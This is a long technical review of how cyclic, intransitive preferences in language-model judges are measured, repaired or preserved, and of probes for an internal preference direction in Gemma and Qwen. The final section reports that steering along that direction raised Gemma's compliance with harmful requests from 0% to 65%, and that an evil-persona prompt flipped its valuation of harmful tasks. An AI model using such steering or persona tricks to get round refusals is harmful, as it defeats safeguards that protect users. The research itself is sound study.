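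Finding the tiers is fast, because the time needed grows in proportion to the number of options and arrows. But the method ignores the strength of preferences. In the example, it ties all three options despite the 0.9 for A over B. A single weak arrow can also tie many options. In the earlier example, where a model ranks 50 options perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first, all 50 end up in one tier, even if the probability behind that one arrow is only 0.51.

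*BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) uses tiers to rank documents by their relevance to a search query. Its algorithm, BlitzRank, has a language model compare a few documents at a time and combines the answers into one graph. The paper interprets a cycle as a sign that the model can't consistently separate the documents in it, so it treats them as tied. If a user needs a complete ranking, another signal, such as the score from the original search, can break the ties.

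*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restores some order within each group by counting wins. It treats two responses as tied if the judge's verdict changes with the presentation order, and draws arrows in both directions for a tie. This makes the groups larger. Under this rule, 68% of the responses that the model Qwen2.5-Max judged belonged to a group with inconsistent preferences. For example, if a judge prefers A to B and B to C but its verdict on A and C changes with the presentation order, all three fall into one group. A tie counts as a win for both responses, so A has two wins and B and C have one each. The repaired order puts A first and ties B with C, even though the judge preferred B to C in both presentation orders.

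### Fitting one score per option

A utility model such as Bradley–Terry always returns a consistent order because it gives each option a single score. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which takes little time even for hundreds of options.

If every pair has the same number of answers, the best-fitting scores depend only on each option's total choice probability. A's total is 1.3 (0.9 against B plus 0.4 against C), B's is 0.9 and C's is 0.8. The resulting scores are 0.41 for A, −0.14 for B and −0.28 for C, so the ranking is again A, B, C. But the fitted model predicts probabilities of 0.63 for A over B, 0.53 for B over C and 0.33 for C over A, far from the observed 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

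The fit discards the information about which option beat which. A language model whose choice probabilities exactly matched the predicted ones would get the same three scores, even though its choices would contain no cycle.

More flexible scoring models have the same problem, since no set of scores can represent a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study this limit in reward models, which score responses so that developers can use the scores to train a language model. They assume at least three human labellers with randomly drawn rankings, and show that a cycle in the majority preferences becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

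### Separating the scores from the cyclic remainder

HodgeRank, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced, also gives each option one score, but it keeps a record of what the scores can't explain. It starts with a number y_ij for how strongly the model prefers i to j, such as the log-odds, and chooses the scores that minimize

Σ w_ij · (s_i − s_j − y_ij)²,

where the sum runs over all compared pairs and w_ij is the weight of each pair. If every pair has an answer and all weights are equal, there is a simple solution:

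s_i = (1/n) · Σ_j y_ij.

In the example, the log-odds are 2.20 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. A's score is therefore (2.20 − 0.41)/3 = 0.60, B's is (−2.20 + 1.39)/3 = −0.27 and C's is (−1.39 + 0.41)/3 = −0.33. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic remainder.

| Preference | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
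| B over C | 1.39 | 0.06 | 1.33 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.92 | 1.33 |

The score differences always add up to zero around the cycle, and the remainder is the same for all three pairs. The squared log-odds add up to 6.91 and the squared remainders to 5.30, so the cyclic part, which is the remainder, makes up about 77% of the total. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. When it is large, they see no reason to consider the scores more informative than the cyclic part.

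B and C are almost tied. Their score difference corresponds to a probability of 0.51 for B over C, although the language model picks B 80% of the time, because B's heavy loss to A cancels most of its advantage. If the language model picked A over B with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9, HodgeRank would put C above B. The Bradley–Terry model would still put B ahead, with a total of 0.85 to C's 0.80. The methods differ because a 0.05 change in probability shifts log-odds more near 0 or 1, but shifts the Bradley–Terry totals by the same amount everywhere.

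Log-odds also become infinite if a model gives the same answer every time, which is common in small samples. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) avoids this by using the difference between the two choice probabilities, such as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. On this scale, the scores are 0.20, −0.07 and −0.13, and the cyclic share is 82%. B's lead over C is a quarter of A's lead over B, compared with about a fifteenth using log-odds. Because the scale changes the relative gaps between scores, researchers should report which one they used.

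The cyclic share can be above zero even when the choices are transitive, which makes it easy to misread. For example, a judge that follows the ranking A, B, C 90% of the time for every pair has log-odds of 2.20 for A over B, B over C and A over C. Scores could fit these perfectly only if the log-odds for A over C were the sum of the other two, so the cyclic share is 11% although there is no cycle. With 50 options it rises to 32%, because the scores would have to place the first and last options far apart, while the judge prefers the first to the last no more strongly than it prefers any option to the next one in the ranking.

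The same problem arises if a researcher enters every preference as 1 or −1. Jiang and colleagues point out that the three preferences in a triple then add up to 1 or −1 if they are transitive, and to 3 or −3 if they form a cycle. Transitive triples therefore add to the curl, the part of the remainder that comes from triples, although *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) suggests that the curl is negligible when few triples are cyclic. The cyclic share of a perfect ranking of 50 options is again 32%. A large remainder shows that one score per option fits badly, but a researcher has to check the arrows to see whether there is a cycle.

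Keeping the remainder can help predict choices. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic term to the usual score difference. In the example, adding 1.33 to each score difference reproduces all three probabilities exactly. Two score differences and one cyclic term can fit any three probabilities, so the exact fit isn't evidence for such a model. Evidence would have to come from predicting choices that weren't used to fit it.

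### When the order depends on the method or the data

The minimum feedback arc set isn't always unique. If all three probabilities in a cycle are equal, as in the adviser example, three rankings are equally good. Two separate cycles of this kind allow nine. An algorithm usually returns only one of these rankings, and which one may depend on the order of the options in a file. The Bradley–Terry model and HodgeRank give equal scores to the options within each of these cycles, which makes the tie visible.

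When two repairs have nearly equal weight, a small change in one probability can change the ranking sharply. If the probability of C over A is 0.79 in the example, the minimum-weight repair gives A, B, C. At 0.81, the minimum-weight repair removes B over C instead and gives C, A, B, so C moves from last place to first. HodgeRank on log-odds gives A, C, B in both cases, and no score changes by more than about 0.04. Researchers who use feedback arc sets could resample the answers many times and report how often each option ranks above each of the others.

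With complete, equally weighted data, the first option in the Kemeny ranking always has a higher Borda score than the last, according to a theorem by Saari and Merlin that Jiang and colleagues cite. Likewise, the Kemeny ranking always places the option with the highest Borda score above the one with the lowest. The two rankings can otherwise differ in any way.

Weights also matter when some pairs have many more answers than others. Suppose the model compared A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, but C with A only 10 times. Weighting HodgeRank by the number of answers puts most of the remainder on the last pair. B's lead over C grows from 0.06 to 1.05, which corresponds to a 0.74 probability of choosing B over C. This is reasonable because the cycle may not exist. A fair coin would favour C over A at least 6 times out of 10 in 38% of cases.

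However, a strong preference can be unreliable. *TadA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for protein engineering, combines measurements from 31 experimental rounds and removes the cycles with a weighted feedback arc set. It gives more weight to larger measured differences because it assumes noise affects them less. For language models, this assumption holds for random variation between answers but not for biases. A judge that nearly always picks the longer response produces choice probabilities close to 1 whenever the lengths differ, so a weighted repair is least likely to remove those arrows.

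Missing pairs can hide a cycle and determine the ranking. If the researcher never compares C with A, all four methods return A, B, C, and HodgeRank fits the other two preferences perfectly. If the missing pair is B and C, the ranking is C, A, B, and if the missing pair is A and B, the ranking is B, C, A.

BlitzRank skips pairs to save computation. If A beats B and B beats C, it infers that A ranks above C without asking about that pair. In the example, with three documents and two per question, its rules would make it stop after two answers, so it would never discover the cycle. If it starts with A and B, it returns C, A, B, but if it starts with B and C, it returns A, B, C. Agrawal and colleagues count either result as correct because any order is acceptable within a tied tier. But the user wouldn't learn that the documents were tied unless BlitzRank also asked about the third pair.

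Missing pairs can also add a harmonic part to HodgeRank's remainder, separate from the curl. This happens when four options form a cycle but no three of them have all been compared with each other. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) describes the harmonic part as global inconsistency and the curl as local inconsistency. In the loop of comparisons from Blumer and colleagues' main experiment, all inconsistency would be harmonic.

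Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the curl is large and the harmonic part small, the order of closely ranked options is unreliable but the broad ranking is sound. For example, people may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still agree that they prefer the second group to the first. However, the harmonic part is always zero when every pair has an answer, so even a strong cycle between the 1st, 50th and 100th options would count as local. A researcher therefore has to check which triples have a large curl to find out whether the broad ranking is sound.

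### Can a cycle show which answer is wrong?

A cycle shows that three preferences can't all fit one ranking, but it doesn't show which of them is mistaken. HodgeRank gives each pair in the example a remainder of 1.33 because spreading the error evenly minimizes the sum of squared errors. The equal remainders don't mean that the three answers are equally wrong. Jiang and colleagues also discuss a version that minimizes absolute errors, which is less sensitive to outliers. This version can't identify the mistake in the example either, because the total error is 3.99 whether it is all assigned to one pair or divided among the three.

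Other comparisons can help identify wrong arrows if the errors are random. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that there is a true ranking and that each arrow independently points the right way with the same probability p > 0.5. They argue that arrows in many cycles are more likely to be errors. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers the worst response to the best. Any response ranked between them completes a cycle if the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². If the judge had compared the best and worst correctly, a cycle would require it to get both of the other comparisons wrong, which has the smaller probability (1 − p)².

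With eight responses and p = 0.8, a wrong arrow between the best and worst responses is part of 3.84 cycles of three on average, while a correct one is part of only 0.24. The difference shrinks for responses that are closer in the ranking. Neighbours have no response between them, so wrong and correct arrows are each part of 0.96 cycles on average. Liu, Zhang and colleagues claim that wrong arrows are part of more cycles at any distance, but their argument supports this only for responses with others between them.

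They also ran simulations with 8 to 12 responses and values of p from 0.7 to 0.9. On average, 85% of the arrows that the greedy algorithm removed were errors, compared with 20% of all arrows. This share rose from 76% with eight responses to 92% with twelve. Elsewhere, the same appendix gives 50% to 70% without explaining the difference. The simulated errors came from the same model assumed in the argument, so the simulations test the algorithm but not whether real judges make errors of this kind.

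Even under these assumptions, a single cycle of three gives little evidence about which arrows are wrong. If p is 0.8 and all rankings are equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that exactly one arrow is wrong and a 20% chance that two are. On average, 1.2 of the three arrows are wrong, so each has a 40% chance of being wrong, and whichever one the algorithm removes is more likely to be right than wrong.

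The argument fails when many comparisons share a bias. Suppose the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D, and that C and D are much longer than the others. The judge compares A, B and C correctly with one another, and correctly prefers C to D, which is about as long. But its bias towards length makes it prefer D to both A and B. This produces two cycles:

- C over D, D over A, A over C
- C over D, D over B, B over C

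C over D is the only arrow in both cycles, so a repair that treats all arrows equally removes it. The resulting order is D, A, B, C, which puts the worst response first. The repair has discarded the judge's only correct verdict about D because it was outnumbered by two errors with the same cause. The other methods don't rank D last either. Grouping ties all four responses, and if the judge is equally confident about every pair, the Bradley–Terry model and HodgeRank tie D with A for first place.

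As with position bias, repeating the questions wouldn't help. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets random errors and may remove valid preferences if a judge weighs several qualities against each other. Detecting the bias in this example requires information from outside the graph, such as human verdicts on some of the pairs or a test of whether the judge still prefers a shorter version of D with the same content.

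## Where has graph repair been applied, and did it help?

Researchers have applied graph repair to a judge's verdicts, to the data used to train a judge, and to the rewards used to train another model. Judges trained on repaired data produce fewer cycles on new texts, but agree with people about as often as judges trained on unrepaired data. Models trained on repaired rewards score slightly higher on some benchmarks, though it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the repair.

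Removing the cycles from a judge's output always brings the cycle rate to zero, even if the judge chose at random, so a zero rate after repair is not evidence that the judge has improved. A lower cycle rate is evidence of improvement only when measured on new, unrepaired comparisons. Even then, the judge may have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

### Repairing the verdicts

Repairing verdicts doesn't change the model that gave them. The developer computes a ranking from the verdicts, but the model would produce the same kinds of cycles if it compared the texts again. BlitzRank and the round-robin tournament by Xu and colleagues both work this way. To show that such a repair helps, researchers have to check whether the repaired ranking agrees with people better than a simpler ranking from the same verdicts does, such as a count of each text's wins.

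*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* describes a method that merges the preference graphs of several judges before removing cycles. Merging can help on its own, just as asking one judge repeatedly can. If three judges share one correct ranking and each follows it 80% of the time, with independent errors, taking the majority vote lowers the cycle rate from 16% to 9%. A fair test of the repair would therefore compare results from the merged graph with and without its cycles removed.

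Merging judgments doesn't correct a bias that the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. It can also create cycles that no single judge produced, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, and removing such a cycle may require following one judge's preference over the others'.

### Repairing the data used to train a judge

Training on repaired data changes the judge's weights, so it can affect verdicts on texts that the judge has never seen. Liu, Guo and colleagues developed a method of this kind called REPAIR. It starts with pairwise comparisons between several summaries of the same text and works as follows:

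1. Give each summary a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons.
2. Rank the summaries by this score.
3. Write out every comparison that the ranking implies, in both presentation orders.
4. Optionally, add the negated version of each comparison, which asks for the worse summary.

REPAIR changes more than the cyclic labels. If annotators preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, then B and C each have one win and one loss. REPAIR treats them as tied and drops the label that put B above C, although no other label contradicted it. It also adds labels that no annotator gave. A summary that won its only comparison scores 1, so it ranks above one that won five out of six and scores 0.67, even if no annotator compared the two.

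The researchers tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries. These were already mostly consistent, with no cycle in 98.4% of the sampled sets of five, probably in part because annotators had compared only some of the pairs. To add cycles for REPAIR to remove, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6%. REPAIR turned these 14,800 noisy comparisons into 30,900 comparisons without cycles. The researchers then trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the noisy and the refined data and tested them on 200 other texts.

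| Training data | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice in both orders | Correct answer to the negated question | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy labels | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| Refined labels | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| Refined and negated labels | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 69.7% |

The judge trained on refined labels produced fewer cycles on new texts, which the refinement itself didn't guarantee. But most of the improvement came from training on the noisy labels, and the refinement didn't increase agreement with people. Training on one kind of consistency also didn't transfer to another, since the judge got better at negated questions only when the training data included them.

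The refined dataset was twice as large as the noisy one, which could explain part of its advantage. When Liu, Guo and colleagues cut it to the same size, the share of sets without a cycle still rose from 92.4% to 96.3%, but agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. The refined data also showed each pair in both orders, which by itself should reduce position bias and the cycles it causes. Training on the noisy labels in both orders would have isolated this effect.

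Scores also varied between experiments. The untrained model had no cycle in 81.1% of sets in one and 84.7% in another, a gap as large as the effect of the refinement. Still, refined labels led to fewer cycles than noisy ones in every comparison, including when the researchers ranked the summaries with a Bradley–Terry model or Elo ratings (the system used in chess) instead of win–loss scores.

Random flips are also the kind of error that graph repair handles best, unlike errors from a shared bias. The experiment therefore shows that REPAIR can undo some of the harm from random noise, but not that it would improve the original human labels, which had few cycles.

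### Does a more consistent judge rank better?

A second experiment by Liu, Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing practical benefits. They trained judges to compare passages by relevance to a search query, then used each judge in PairS, an algorithm that ranks texts by merge sort. PairS needs at most 25 comparisons to sort ten passages, instead of 45, because it infers the rest by transitivity. An inconsistent judge can therefore distort the ranking more than it would if the algorithm compared every pair.

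The judge trained on noisy labels produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.581 with the reference rankings. Training on refined labels raised the correlation to 0.610, although the two judges were about equally accurate on single pairs (74.7% and 75.0%). This is the study's best evidence that consistency has value beyond accuracy. However, the reference rankings came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the correlation doesn't measure agreement with people. Averaging the first judge's probabilities over both presentation orders raised its correlation to 0.603, nearly as much as refinement did. This requires no retraining but doubles the number of comparisons.

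The researchers also point to models they hadn't trained. Phi-3-mini was slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo on pairs of summaries but more transitive, and PairS ranked summaries better with it (a correlation of 0.339 against 0.335). The difference is tiny, and Mistral-7B is a counterexample from the same test. It was the second most transitive of the five models but produced the worst rankings, with a correlation of 0.277. Transitivity doesn't make consistently wrong judgments useful, and Mistral-7B was also the least accurate model on pairs.

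### Do ambiguous pairs cause the cycles?

Yu and colleagues' method, ELSPR, removes training data instead of adding it. It first repairs the graph as described earlier, by grouping the responses that lie on a common cycle and ordering them by wins. It then keeps only the verdicts that agree with the repaired graph.

In the earlier example, a judge prefers A to B and B to C in both presentation orders, but changes its verdict on A and C when they swap places. The repaired order puts A first and ties B with C. ELSPR keeps the three verdicts that favour A, two over B and one over C. It drops the verdict that favours C over A and both verdicts on B and C, although those two agreed with each other.

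In a test of ELSPR, Qwen2.5-Max compared the answers of 14 chatbots to questions from AlpacaEval, and filtering removed about 20% of its verdicts. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either all the verdicts or only those left after filtering, and had it compare the answers of seven other chatbots. Before training, 81.5% of the answers it judged belonged to an inconsistent group. Training on all the verdicts reduced this to 64.3%, and training on the filtered set reduced it to 50.5%. The difference was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, at 61% and 48%.

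The study includes a good control, a Qwen model trained after removing 20% of the verdicts at random. When each model judged answers to the questions it had trained on, the average was 60% with either random removal or no removal, but 47% with ELSPR. The choice of verdicts to remove therefore mattered, not just the smaller amount of data.

It is less clear what improved, because the measure also responds to position bias. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that when it compares two answers next to each other in the ranking, its verdict depends on which it sees first. Those pairs are treated as ties, which link all seven answers into one group. The measure then counts 100% of the answers as inconsistent, although there is no cycle of strict preferences. The fall from 64.3% to 50.5% may therefore reflect less position bias as well as fewer cycles. Filtering also helped much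 less when the prompt allowed the judge to declare a tie. The average share of answers in inconsistent groups was 78% without filtering and 75% with it, and filtering increased inconsistency on one of the five question sets.

Agreement with people rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1% on average, or about four of the 650 test questions. None of the five filtered datasets lowered it, so making the data more consistent at least doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

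In the published version of the paper, Yu and colleagues attribute the cycles largely to training data with inherently ambiguous pairs. Human annotators who checked the data for them agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded pairs and 52.6% of the retained ones. The model's verdicts matched people's on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the retained data. Some of this second gap comes from the filter's design, because when a verdict changes with the presentation order, one of the two versions must contradict whatever people prefer, and ELSPR always discards at least one of them.

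These figures show that the discarded pairs were hard to judge, but they don't show that such pairs cause most cycles. Filtering removed only about a fifth of the measured inconsistency, and half of the remaining answers still belonged to inconsistent groups. The Qwen model was also at its most inconsistent before it was trained on any of this data.

"Ambiguous" can also mean two things. Two answers may be almost equally good, so verdicts on them are close to random. Or they may have different strengths, as in an example from the preprint by Yu and colleagues. Answer A ranks first in rigour, second in vividness and third in richness. B ranks first in richness, second in rigour and third in vividness. C ranks first in vividness, second in richness and third in rigour. A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. ELSPR would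 treat this cycle like one caused by noise and, with no other answers to compare, discard all of the verdicts, so the trained judge would learn nothing about how to weigh rigour against vividness.

### Repairing the rewards used to train a model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge compares them, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. A common reward is an answer's win rate against the others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead remove the cycles with a greedy algorithm, then reward each answer with its wins minus its losses in the remaining graph. This training changes the model that writes the answers but not the judge. The researchers tested how well the trained model writes, but not whether its preferences are consistent.

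In their data, with four answers per prompt, between 5.0% (GPT-5.2) and 8.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of groups contained cycles, compared with the 62.5% expected if a coin flip decided each comparison, with no ties. Repair therefore changes few rewards in groups of four, although larger groups contain more cycles.

Repairing a cycle in a group of answers doesn't always help. If three answers beat each other in a circle, their win rates are equal and training favours none of them. Removing one verdict produces a best and a worst answer, but if the verdicts are equally strong, training may then reward an answer only for its place in a list.

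The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives average scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Each training method ran five times, and the numbers after "±" are standard deviations.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rate, with cycles | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
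| Random arrow removed from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Random arrow reversed in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank scores | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Greedy repair | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Removing random arrows eliminates cycles as completely as the greedy repair does, but it scored no better than leaving the cycles in. Making the graph acyclic is evidently not enough to improve training, so if the greedy repair helps, it must be because of which arrows it removes.

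The greedy repair beats the plain win rate by 1.3 points, but a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the lead could plausibly be due to chance. The HodgeRank result is another reason for caution. When the judge has compared every pair and each verdict counts as 1, 0 or −1, an answer's HodgeRank score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in scale between these scores and win rates. The two rewards are therefore equivalent if a tie counts as half a win. Their results still differ by 0.9 points, so chance or the treatment of ties can produce a gap about 70% as large as the one credited to the repair.

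Other results from Liu, Zhang and colleagues are more favourable. The greedy repair beat the win rate under all four judge prompts they tried, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations graded from 1 to 10, it raised the score from 7.58 to 8.06, well beyond the variation between runs. In a second experiment, with Qwen3-8B and another training algorithm, the score rose from 6.89 to 7.46. But a judge that scored each answer separately, and so could not produce cycles, led to scores of 7.93 and 7.32 in the same two experiments, so the win rate seems to have been a weak baseline on this benchmark. Language models graded all three benchmarks in the study, so it's unknown whether people would prefer the answers.

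Training on the repaired rewards also outperformed other methods, such as direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with at most 50.0 for the other methods. However, training on the win rate without repair scored 51.9, so most of this lead doesn't depend on removing cycles.

A low cycle rate can be misleading. One of the four judge prompts told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt. With that prompt, 2.3% of groups had cycles, compared with 5.7% to 6.7% for the others, because ties produce no arrows. But the judge was also least accurate with that prompt, recognizing the better answer 77% of the time, compared with 82% to 86% for the others.

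### Models that keep the cycles

Some researchers argue that cycles contain information and that training should preserve them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that human preferences can be cyclic, which rules out a reward model with one score per answer. A model that reads two answers together can represent cycles, but it has to process every pair. They build on the general preference model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers v and then compares the lists:

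s(i, j) = v_iᵀ W v_j.

The matrix W ensures that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

In the simplest case, every answer is a point on a circle and the score is the sine of the angle from one point to the other. Three points spaced 120 degrees apart behave like rock, paper and scissors. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so each beats the next with a probability of 0.70. But no fourth point can beat all three, because a point beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and three evenly spaced points don't fit in half a circle. Huang and colleagues prove that representing answers with longer lists of numbers can allow such a winner, but that for any fixed length, there are some cycles in which no answer can beat every member.

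Their solution is to add an ordinary score r for each answer:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + v_iᵀ W v_j.

If the fourth answer's r is 2 points higher than the other three's, its total score against each of them is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so it wins at least 73% of the time. The other three can still beat each other in a circle. HodgeRank similarly splits preferences into scores and a cyclic remainder, but here the model computes both parts from the text, so it can predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared.

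On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model did better than both the Bradley–Terry model and the general preference model. The improvement was 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it as the base model. The researchers emphasize its strong results on questions where several answers tie, but a Bradley–Terry model can also represent a tie by giving two answers the same score. Direct evidence for the cyclic part would be the model correctly predicting reliable cycles in human choices it wasn't trained on.

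### Nash equilibrium instead of a ranking

If preferences are cyclic, no answer is best, so a developer has to decide what to train a model towards. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from 2024, treats this as a game between two models that answer the same prompt. The goal is a model that no opponent beats more than half the time:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

Here π and π′ are the two models' probability distributions over answers, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

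In the example from the discussion of repair algorithms, the model prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.8 and C to A with probability 0.6. The equilibrium is to answer A 37.5% of the time, B 12.5% and C 50%. Any fixed answer beats this mixture exactly half the time, whereas a model that always answered A would lose to C 60% of the time. Removing the weakest arrow, fitting a Bradley–Terry model and HodgeRank all put C last, but the equilibrium uses C most often because it is the only answer that beats A. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is always to give that answer, even if there are cycles among the rest.

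Huang and colleagues train the model toward the equilibrium in stages, first emphasizing the ordinary scores and then gradually giving more weight to the cyclic part. The trained model won 44.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for answer length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard. Both results were higher than those of an earlier Nash method, whether it used a Bradley–Terry model or the general preference model. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether representing cycles caused the gain, because the new method changes both the preference model and the training schedule. Both benchmarks also use language models as judges.

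An equilibrium also preserves the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example of length bias, the true order was A, B, C, D, but the judge preferred the long answer D to both A and B. If every verdict is certain, the equilibrium is to give A, C and D a third of the time each, so the model would often give D, the worst answer, and never give B, the second best.

### When each approach fits

Repairing verdicts suits a leaderboard or a search engine, which needs a single ranking even when the judge is inconsistent. It requires no access to the model's weights. The developer should also publish the share of verdicts that contradict the ranking. Repairing training data makes more sense when the labels contain many independent errors and the judge will work inside a sorting algorithm that relies on transitivity. Repairing rewards is easy to try because the graph computation takes less than a millisecond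 per group, but the developer needs several training runs with the plain win rate to compare against before they can tell whether it helps.

Representing preference cycles, or training towards an equilibrium, is worth the added complexity only if the cycles reappear in new samples, persist when the presentation order changes, and also appear in people's preferences. The cycle among answers that differ in rigour, vividness and richness might meet these conditions. Even then, a model that alternates between the three styles at random suits a varied group of users better than it suits one person who always wants rigour. For that person, the judge should weight the three qualities as they do.

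## Do models hold an internal scale on which they rank options?

At least one language model, Gemma-3-27B, has an internal direction that works partly like a preference scale. A task's position along it predicts how readily the model chooses the task, and shifting that position changes the choice. But this doesn't show that the model's choices are transitive. The method used to find the direction assigned every task a single score, whereas a model could score an option differently depending on the alternative.

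### A direction that predicts and steers task choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal scale in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They fitted a Thurstone model to the choices to give each task one utility, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

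They then showed the model each task on its own and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the utilities of 4,000 tasks. On tasks not used in training, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87.

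A probe could do well just by recognizing what a task is about. Gemma's least preferred tasks were harmful requests, so a probe that only detected harm could partly predict the utilities. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers and makes no choices. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately, and the gap was larger on new topics. The activations of the models that made the choices therefore contain information about the utilities that this encoder's output lacks, though a better encoder might narrow the gap.

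A more demanding test keeps the task the same and changes how the model values it. When the prompt said "you adore cheese" or the opposite, the change in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The researchers also told Gemma to play an evil character and filled in answers to harmful requests and to harmless ones on the same topics. When they read the probe's scores after the answer, the harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower than the harmless ones without the character and 1.2 points higher with it. The encoder's gap shrank but did not reverse. The probe's gap also narrowed without reversing in Qwen, and in Gemma when the researchers read the score before the answer.

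To test whether the direction can affect choices, the researchers steered Gemma while it read pairs of tasks. They added the direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest steering against it to about 99% with the strongest steering in its favour. They ran every pair in both orders, so an effect that only favoured one answer label would have cancelled out. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect, and when both tasks were harmless, steering in favour of one barely raised its chance of being chosen.

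### Where the effect stops

The same method failed on Qwen. Its probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's, but steering changed the chance of choosing a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs, and much stronger steering didn't help.

One possible reason is that the best direction for reading a property is often not the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found this for truthfulness and sentiment in every model it tested. Steering worked better along directions closer to the mean difference (the average activation for one class minus the average for the other). Gilg and colleagues steered Qwen along the probe's direction, so the pilot doesn't show that Qwen lacks a scale. Steering along the mean difference between high-utility and low-utility tasks would be a useful follow-up.

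Even in Gemma, the choices don't seem to depend on the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations at every token, Gemma's usual choice stayed the same for 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions had a larger effect, leaving 75% to 96% of choices unchanged. They suggest that many other directions also contribute to the choice. They add that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter, but the result for random directions makes this less likely.

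*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) provides terms for these differences. Information is available if the activations encode it, and recruited if the model spontaneously uses it when choosing. A choice is susceptible to information if changing the encoded information can change the choice. Gemma's direction is available and Gemma's choices are susceptible to it, but there is little evidence that the model recruits it. For Qwen, the evidence supports only availability.

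The direction also affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it to all tokens raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and the probe gives true and false statements clearly different scores. The direction may therefore reflect a broad contrast between good and bad, or several related properties that a single probe can't separate.

Some of this carries over between personas. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character, and fitted utilities for each. The probe trained without any persona predicted every character's utilities better than the default utilities did. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default ones and +0.24 with the probe's predictions, though the latter explains only about 6% of the variation. Steering along the same direction moved the characters' choices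 from about 5% to 95% on average. Transfer failed when the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in the prompt.

A single direction can encode several orderings, because each task's position along it changes with the persona. If a model switched personas between answers, its choices would follow a mixture of orderings, even if one direction encoded them all.

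### Verdicts, delays and numbers

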